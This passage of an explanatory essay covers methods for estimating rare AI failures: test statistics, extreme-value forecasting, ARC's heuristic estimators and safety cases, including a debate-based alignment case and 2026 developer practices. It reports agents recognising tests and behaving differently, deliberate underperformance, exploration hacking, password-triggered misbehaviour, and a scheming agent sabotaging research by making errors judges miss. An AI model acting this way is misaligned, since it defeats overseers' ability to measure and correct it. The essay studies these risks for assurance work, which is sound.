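| Keep the chance that a model with rate p passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
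| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The eight test sets that Kaur reviews have at most 2,100 prompts each, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a test with no failures can't shift the odds by even a factor of 2 when p is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that developers should then stop enlarging the test set and look for other kinds of evidence.

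By the same comparison, a single harmful output in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a clean record only when the expected rate of harm is below about 0.13%. If a model was expected to fail on 2% of the prompts and fails on only one, the result favours the safer hypothesis.

A result can shift the odds towards one of two hypotheses without showing that the favoured hypothesis is true. With p = 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts has a probability of about 0.5% under the higher rate and 7% under the lower one. The result is unlikely under both rates and would be more likely if the true rate were lower still. The plain upper limit of 0.57% doesn't depend on the choice of the two rates, and it excludes the higher rate but not the lower one. The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption about budgets, and cheaper testing could raise that ceiling.

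Kaur's most useful advice is for testers who adapt their attack to the model's answers. A hundred connected attempts form one campaign, which counts as one trial. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together would raise the odds by less than that. So besides reporting how often an attack succeeds, testers need to try it on a model they know to be unsafe and on one they know to be acceptable. Developers rarely report doing this.

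Published reports often lack even simpler information, such as exact counts of harmful cases and trials. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both. It was in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, where 4 of 328 prompts were flagged. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

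### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Counting failures discards information, because a prompt that nearly produced a harmful answer counts the same as one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour being tested for. Many prompts that seem harmless have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. The paper uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to predict the highest among many more.

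They rely on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores follow the pattern called Gumbel. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The assumption then implies that, for large n,

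−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten highest scores in the sample.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will exceed 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no harmful answer would therefore have reason to expect one when a much larger number of people use the model.

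In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers measured how likely each prompt was to elicit a particular harmful answer from several Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some errors were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

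They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as one telling it to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here they could compare probabilities directly. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the sample made the bad choice the more likely one, and in those cases the error was 0.14.

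These results suggest that a few hundred prompts can give useful warning of how a model will behave across tens of thousands. The researchers expect the method to extend to millions or billions of prompts, but they did not test forecasts at that scale. The power law is an observed pattern with some theoretical support, not a proved bound, and a behaviour with a separate cause could break it. For example, if an agent misbehaves only when a request contains a certain password, the ten highest scores in a sample without the password contain no evidence of the misbehaviour.

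### When tests differ from later use

Every method so far assumes that test cases are drawn in the same way as the cases that come up in later use. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that if the test cases and later cases were combined, along with their results, every ordering would be equally likely. Jones and colleagues met this condition by drawing both groups from one pool, and say they didn't study what happens when the two differ.

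Even if a network passes every test, that places no limit on how often it will fail in use unless we assume something about how the tests relate to that use. Kaur argues that a network could fail on only one kind of request, and that this kind could be arbitrarily rare in the tests but make up nearly all of the later use.

Tests can still bound the failure rate in use if the requests differ from the test requests by a limited amount. If no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the tests. But w can easily be large. Suppose a new fraud made up 1 in 100,000 of the bank's test requests and, a month later, makes up 1 in 100 real ones. Then w is 1,000, and the bound from 10,000 tests without a failure rises from 0.03% to 30%. There was a 90% chance that those tests didn't include the new fraud at all.

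Fraudsters make such changes likely because they repeat whatever works. A weakness that affects one in a billion random requests may affect thousands of requests the day after somebody discovers it. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real questions to chatbots and found little resemblance. The sets' designers meant them to resemble attacks, so this doesn't show that the sets are bad. Nobody has published a collection of real attacks large enough for comparison.

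Exchangeability can fail even if requests in tests and in use look exactly alike, because it concerns results as well as requests. An agent that can recognise a test, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, may do so from how quickly the test ledger replies. It could then fail at a different rate in tests than in use. Running three billion tests would measure the failure rate in tests more precisely, but wouldn't bring it any closer to the rate in use.

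Researchers found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, but not perfectly. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lead a model to behave differently, though Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately do worse on tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argued that the risk of misuse by people may be easier to assess than the risk from a misaligned system, which may prove intractable to assess. That seems right for statistical tests in particular, because a misaligned system may change how it responds to testers, while a person misusing a system doesn't affect those responses.

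The bank can restore exchangeability by checking real decisions instead of staging tests. Each evening it could pick 10,000 of the day's transfers at random and have staff examine them. The agent can't treat those transfers differently, because the bank picks them after the agent has made its decisions. If all 10,000 are correct, the bank can be 95% confident that the agent was wrong on fewer than 3 in 10,000 of that day's transfers, whatever its goals are.

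This requires putting the agent to work before the evidence has been collected, so the bank should begin with small, reversible transfers. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have formalised a similar idea, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes as "confidence bootstrapping". Operators start with a limited deployment and expand it as safe operation strengthens a conservative prediction of safety in the next period. The prediction still assumes that the next period will be like the last. An agent that behaves well with small transfers but badly with large ones would therefore pass every stage until the transfers became large, when the bank could lose the most money.

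## Estimates from a network's internals that fall short of proof

If the bank checks 10,000 random transfers a day, it will take about 270 years on average to find a failure that occurs once in a billion transfers. Its customers make fifty million transfers a day, so they will encounter such a failure every 20 days on average. The network's parameters determine how often it fails on any given set of requests, so some researchers want to calculate that frequency from the parameters, and will accept an approximate answer without a proof.

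### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

The number of requests the bank's network approves, out of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ possible ones, is a mathematical fact, like the digits of π. People can still be unsure of it because nobody can do that much arithmetic. This is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it. Under that theory, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem. Yet it seems sensible to give a 10% probability to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π being a 7, since nobody has calculated it.

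*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign such probabilities by running an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10p stands for a probability of 10%. Each day, a theorem prover may add to the list of proved sentences, and traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program that chooses its trades based on the prices, and its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

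The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that a computer can generate such prices for any theorem prover. Roughly, the computer simulates a growing list of traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades make almost no money.

Some sentences have no proof or disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only on a proof would price provability instead of truth. Logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with what the prover has shown so far.

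In the long run, the price of every provable sentence is guaranteed to approach £1. If the price of some theorem kept falling below 90p, a trader could buy a share each time and gain at least 10p on each one once the proof appeared. Its gains would grow without limit, which the definition rules out. Prices can also become reasonable before a proof is found. If no efficient program predicts the digits of π better than chance, the price on day n of "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10p, long before anyone could calculate the digit.

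None of this limits the error on a given day. A trader that profits from absurd prices for the first million days, and gains nothing afterwards, has made only a finite gain, so it hasn't exploited the market. *Logical Induction* includes a lemma that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. On the day the bank has to decide, the sentence "the network approves no fraud in the set D" could be priced at 99p and still be false.

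The bank also cannot calculate in general how long to wait. If it could compute, for each sentence, a day after which the price would stay within 10p of its final value, it could tell every provable sentence from every refutable one by checking the price on that day. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) raises another objection to logical inductors. A logical inductor doesn't change its probabilities when it first encounters a good argument. It learns to rely on arguments of that kind only after many of them have led to correct predictions. Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research organisation, want a method that takes account of an argument at once.

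These estimates start from a habit of mathematicians. A mathematician who knows the probabilities of A and B, but nothing about how the two are related, estimates the probability of both by multiplying, then revises the estimate if someone points out a relation.

Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are the standard example. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it. The estimate needs correcting because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With all the known corrections included, the net increase is about 30%.

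A correction can also overturn an estimate. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Until it accounts for parity, the same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. A heuristic probability therefore doesn't include the chance that the reasoning has overlooked something.

Christiano and colleagues compare a proof verifier with a "heuristic estimator". A verifier reads a statement and a claimed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". An estimator reads a statement and a set of arguments, and always returns a number. It needs the whole set because one argument may correct another. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimate for a sum equals the sum of its estimates, that it respects proofs, and that repeating an argument does not change the estimate.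 They knew of no estimator with all six.

### The method on a very small network

The two-unit network from the discussion of verification shows how such an estimate works:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the bank wants the probability that y exceeds 1.8. Each input has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The calculation carries these figures forward:

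1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6. It is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/6. Its ReLU turns the negative half into 0, which leaves a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 1/18.
3. Subtracting gives y a mean of 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. If the two units are unrelated, their variances add up to 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9.
4. A normal distribution (the bell curve) with this mean and variance exceeds 1.8 with a probability of about 2.0%.

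The probability that y exceeds 1.8 is exactly 1.5%. This happens either when x₁ ≥ x₂ > 0.9, which has a probability of 0.5%, or when x₁ is the smaller input and the two add up to more than 1.8, which has a probability of 1%.

The units are in fact dependent, because they share the same inputs. Their correlation happens to be zero, so the mean and variance are right and only the shape of the distribution is wrong. This matters mainly in the tail, where the normal curve gives a 0.75% chance that y exceeds 1.98, fifty times the true 0.015%. It also gives a 0.7% chance that y exceeds 2, although interval arithmetic proves that it never does. An estimator that respects proofs would use that bound to correct its estimate.

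Such errors can grow from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer contains a unit that computes ReLU(y − 1.98). Its true average is 0.000001, but an estimate that treats y as normally distributed gives about 0.0012, more than a thousand times too large. If a later layer gives this unit a large weight, the error spreads to everything that layer computes.

To reduce the error, the estimator can track more than means and variances, which are the first two cumulants of a distribution. The third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and later ones describe finer departures from the bell curve, for which the third and all later cumulants are zero. There are also joint cumulants, such as the covariance of two units. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation.

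### Early results on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimates of this kind on real but very small language models, transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight ways of generating random text, they chose 256 tokens that a model ranks first as the next token on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true frequencies by running each model on over four billion random inputs. Each method under test could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no cases.

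Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which makes inputs that seem likely to cause a failure more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if the bank makes a suspicious kind of request a thousand times as common in a test, it counts each failure on such a request as a thousandth of a failure. One method adjusted each token of the input separately and worked better on the smaller models, while the other took account of how tokens interact and worked better on the larger ones.

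A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. It records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. In the small network, 1,000 runs would give 1,000 outputs from each unit, which make a million combinations. On average, 1.1% of these would have y above 1.8. This is below the true 1.5% because in a real run the second unit subtracts little when the sum is close to 2. The last method fitted a normal curve.

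Importance sampling, which searches for bad inputs, gave the best results. The recombination method, the closest of the three to ARC's programme, came second and beat ordinary sampling. The normal curve was barely better than one fixed guess for every token.

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in the recombination method, because importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that produces the rare output. The search fails for some programs, such as SHA-256, a standard program that turns any file into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody can find a file that gives a chosen result, but anyone can estimate that a random file has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of giving it.

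The scores make all four methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, which the chosen measure of error can't handle, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have such frequencies in practice. They propose an error measure that allows zeros, and a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before.

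When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate rare events in language models. A bank worried about ruinous transfers might well prefer a method that tends to overestimate, though its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.

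### Where such estimates now beat sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a more definite target in *Competing with sampling*, which proposes the "matching sampling principle". The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, from which an estimator can do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator must be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure. If it runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets a 1 each time, it may count those hundred results but must not assume that other inputs would also give a 1.

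ARC first met this standard on some purely mathematical problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists examples, including estimates of the share of solutions to random 3SAT-type logical puzzles.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the main result on networks in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The paper covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks like the bank's, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. The parameters are random, as they are before training begins, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The algorithm estimates a particular network's expected output from its parameters by computing cumulants layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

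For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm provably needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, where n is the number of units in a layer. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, high levels of accuracy, and an average over random networks. Experiments with ReLU networks of 256 units per layer partly agreed with it. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth did worse than sampling.

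The estimates are less accurate for deeper networks because each layer adds an approximation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest cumulant tracked, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 16 when K is 4. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

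The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test on a network with four hidden layers, the researchers gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. Sampling with that much computation gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

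These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously tried to make them fast. A faster program could fix that, but the comparisons would still cover only untrained networks.

In a wide network with random parameters, the activity stays close to a bell curve, so the first few cumulants describe it well. Training may create a few important relations that each involve many units, and the algorithm would ignore them. ARC proposes building up a record of which relations matter and updating it whenever training adjusts the parameters.

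So far ARC has partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. ARC has also released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, and says that matching sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, would be a "major research breakthrough". It has since launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that is also about random networks.

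Methods that combine some runs of the model with assumptions about its internal activity have outperformed ordinary sampling on rare outputs of small trained transformers. Methods that use only the parameters have outperformed it on wide, shallow, untrained networks. Neither kind has been shown to work on a large language model.

### Why the bank might still want one

A calculation from the parameters doesn't run the agent, so the agent has no test to recognise. Unlike forecasts that extrapolate from the worst prompts in a sample, such a calculation could also in principle reveal a cause of failure that no sampled prompt had triggered.

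Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the system might receive in use, then estimating how often the system does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. If an estimate of one in 10¹⁵ is correct, and no input is more than a billion times as common in use as in that distribution, the catastrophe rate in use is at most one in a million.

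The bank would also need a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and it doesn't have one for fraud. It would need a mathematical description of the wide distribution too, since ARC's algorithms can't yet work from a collection of real requests.

### What can go wrong with an unproved estimate

Unlike a sound verifier, an estimator can make an unsafe system look safe, and its answer can be wrong by any factor. Suppose a bank's agent handles 50 million requests a day and empties an account only if three internal signals are all on, and each signal is on for one request in a million. If the signals are independent, this happens once in 10¹⁸ requests, or about once in 55 million years. If one hidden cause switches on all three, it happens fifty times a day. An estimator that relies on the presumption of independence gives the first figure until somebody finds the cause.

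This freedom also makes estimates possible where proofs fail. An estimate can rest on the assumption that the leftover errors that weakened the compact proofs mostly cancel. This is usually true, but not if training or an attacker has arranged the errors so that they add up.

Another problem is that somebody has to choose which arguments to give the estimator. Christiano and colleagues show that even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate away from it. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. A company selling the bank an agent could present only the arguments that lower the estimated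 risk, without saying anything false.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Such an estimator would correct for any bias it could predict, but a seller with information about the agent that the estimator lacked could still mislead it. The bank can invite critics to submit their own arguments, which is a reason to let the estimator take a set of arguments as input. However, the bank can't tell whether the critics have found the important ones.

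ARC hopes to avoid this choice by having a program track the network's training and write the explanation as it goes. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation, because it argues that a theorem guaranteeing accuracy, on average over the randomness of training, would make checking unnecessary. This is reasonable if such a theorem exists, but nobody has proved one for networks of practical interest. The bank would also have to make sure that the seller had used the training and explaining programs the theorem describes.

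### Whether every network has an explanation

A trained network's behaviour might also have no short explanation. The network may have stored millions of separate facts, or it may contain something like the hash function SHA-256. ARC allows for much of this. The explanation can be as long as the network and as unreadable to humans, because only the estimator has to use it. Where part of the network's behaviour is effectively random, the estimator can treat it as random or check individual cases, as sampling does.

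The essay *Returning to ARC*, by the centre's returning executive director, divides the remaining doubt into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the author thinks very likely. Physicists and mathematicians almost always manage to explain surprising results eventually. The second is that finding the explanation takes not much more effort than finding the network did, and the author puts this at less than 50–50. Nobody can yet use the parameters of GPT-5.6, a recent language model from OpenAI, to predict how often it will solve simple mathematical problems, so people have to run it and count.

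The record of mathematics is weaker evidence for either bet than it looks, because mathematicians choose which regularities to study and tend to prefer ones that seem explainable, whereas training selects networks only for performance. The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers unnecessary, and says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

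## Safety cases that combine proofs, tests and judgement

A bank that has to decide this month whether to use its network can't wait for better estimates of rare failures. It has a proof about a few lines of code, some test results and the opinions of its fraud specialists, and it needs to work out what they support together. Engineers write safety cases for this purpose. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for an organised argument that an AI system is safe in a specific setting, either during training or in use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

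A safety case starts with a top claim about the system in a stated use. Its writers break this claim into sub-claims, and those into further sub-claims, until evidence supports each one directly. The evidence may be a proof, a test result or a survey of experts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation in which an argument links each claim to the sub-claims or evidence below it. If the sub-claims don't logically imply the claim above them, the writers must add a side-claim that explains why the sub-claims are enough. The notation also has a place for defeaters, which are claims that would undermine the evidence if they were true.

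### A safety case for the bank's network

Suppose the bank wants to use the network for small transfers in November. The top claim in its safety case is that wrong approvals will cost customers no more than £12,000 a day on average. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network can approve at most 100,000 transfers a day, of at most £200 each | A proof about the code between the network and the ledger |
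| On transfers like October's, the network wrongly approves fewer than 3 in 10,000 | Staff checked 10,000 random October transfers and found no wrong approvals |
| No kind of transfer will be more than twice as common in November as in October | The judgement of the bank's fraud specialists |

The top claim follows from the sub-claims by multiplication. The error rate could double to 6 in 10,000, which would mean 60 wrong approvals a day. At £200 each, these would total £12,000 a day.

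Suppose the bank is 99.9% confident in the first sub-claim, 95% in the second and 80% in the third. (Strictly, 95% confidence in a test result isn't a 95% probability.) The probability that at least one sub-claim is false is at most 0.1% + 5% + 20% = 25.1%, so the probability that all three are true is at least 74.9%. It can't exceed 80%, the probability of the third.

The judgement about November therefore limits confidence in the whole case. With about 23,000 clean tests instead of 10,000, the bank could be 99.9% confident in the second sub-claim, but total confidence would rise only to 79.8%. A better proof would add even less. If fraudsters find a weakness and make one rare kind of transfer a thousand times as common, the limit on losses rises to £6 million a day.

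The bank can rely less on the judgement by proving a stronger guarantee. If the code stopped the network after 60 approvals a day, losses could never exceed £12,000, whatever the fraudsters did, but the network would be almost useless. A more practical change is to have staff check a random sample every evening, so that the judgement has to cover only the next day.

### Evidence that fails together

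Whether the three doubts are related hardly matters, because the answer lies between 74.9% and 80% either way. Dependence matters much more when two pieces of evidence are supposed to support each other.

Suppose two teams review the network separately, and each has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both pass a dangerous network is 1%. If both work from the same list of known frauds, they may overlook the same ones, and that chance could be as high as 10%. The reports would look the same either way, so the bank has to find out how the teams worked.

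Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Independence will be hard to establish for a system that can recognise tests. Such a system could behave well both in ordinary evaluations and in honeypots, which are tests that tempt it to misbehave while it seems unobserved. Both results would then be misleading because the system had recognised the tests.

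### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write in *Assurance 2.0* that they have seen existing methods struggle with autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. They keep the structure of claims and evidence but want the arguments to be mostly deductive, so that it is clear where the doubt lies. They also want a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might be wrong.

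*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim. For the bank, it might be complaints about 200 frauds in one day's 100,000 transfers, a rate of 20 in 10,000. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for a claim. If the staff saw the network's verdict before they checked each transfer, they may have agreed with it too readily, and their clean record would be weak evidence even if the network is good.

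The writers must refute each defeater, change the system to address it, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries this on a case about cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. As an exercise, it supposes that monitoring would find the attacks but sometimes late, treats this doubt as minor, and leaves it out when weighing the evidence. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for acceptable doubt, so the people who write and approve each case must choose one.

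Their choice depends partly on the consequences of being wrong or of waiting, as it did for Kant's doctor. Bloomfield and Rushby also deny that a single measure can express confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The bank's 74.9% helps find the weakest branch, but it leaves out any defeater nobody has thought of.

### An alignment case based on debate

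Buhl and colleagues apply the method to a much harder claim. An AI company uses an agent to do AI research and wants to argue that the agent won't sabotage the work, for example by faking results, although it is able to.

The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, doing the equivalent of one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. People can't easily judge such papers, so the company trains the agent through debate. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. A model that simulates human judges decides the smallest claims, and the result determines the debaters' rewards.

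The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could earn much more by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the share below a slightly larger number, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

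Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so for the second claim Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of an imaginary procedure, M, which works through every possible argument and counterargument. If each claim splits into five others, and this repeats for ten levels, M must ask its judges almost ten million questions. A debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments, but it can still be informative, much as one game of Go is evidence of who plays better even though the players try only a few of the possible moves.

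An older theorem shows that debaters with unlimited computing power can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on a very large class of problems. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw M would expose but neither side can find in a reasonable time. The sketch relies on a new protocol that should make such arguments a losing strategy, but the proof was still forthcoming when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

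That proof would be about an idealised game, and several of the other premises need evidence about the actual agent or its judges.

| Premise | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium | A proof |
| In equilibrium, debate gives nearly the same answers as M | A proof |
| Small changes in M's inputs don't change its answers | None yet |
| Training actually finds the equilibrium | Flattening rewards, and a theorem about simpler games |
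| The agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it more | No reliable method yet |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, some on questions with known answers |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Experts' analysis of possible attacks |

The lack of a method for the fifth premise is a major gap. An agent might avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, for instance by never using a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They would rather look for it than for "scheming", because whether an agent is giving up reward is a fairly precise question and doesn't require them to define safe goals for a set of parameters. But the case then only limits how often the agent is wrong, and doesn't establish what its goals are.

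In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

The limit on errors also doesn't rule out sabotage by itself, because errors can cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If its errors are independent, ten will occur together in about one run in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same average, so the error rate alone allows sabotage in up to 10% of runs. This part of the case therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on how many there are, although Buhl and colleagues describe it as straightforward. Further training would discourage only the errors that the judges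 catch, and a scheming agent would choose ones they miss.

A similar problem remains however long the agent is in use. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. The suggested limit on the loss, compared with an aligned system, is proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term shrinks per decision as T grows because retraining corrects the agent's drift, but the second stays at ρε′ per decision because retraining uses the same imperfect debates.

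The sketch applies only where a few mistakes cannot do great damage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", but they think it useful for identifying which evidence is missing. That seems right, since the table shows that even with a complete proof about debate, most of the safety case would still need to be established.

### What developers wrote in 2026

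In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model.

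The guidelines ask developers to remove rewards for cheating, measure how often models recognise tests, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically. These measures produce test results, logs and reports of attempted break-ins, and people have to judge whether this evidence is good enough.

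Incidents in July 2026 showed that some developers' assumptions about how well their test environments isolated models were wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that it relies heavily on security and isolation during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Its conclusions therefore rest mainly on evidence about the barriers around the model, as in the first branch of the bank's case, but OpenAI tests these barriers by having its strongest models attack them and doesn't claim to have proved them secure.

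Most of the people who check these cases work for OpenAI. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also oversees some decisions, according to the November post.

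Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They contain factual information, threat models, evidence, safeguards, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A threat model describes how harm might come about, so judgement largely determines which evidence counts. Anthropic promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since questioned a risk report's methodology while agreeing that the risk is low.

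Outsiders gained more access in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). In a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is progressing, METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, but Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

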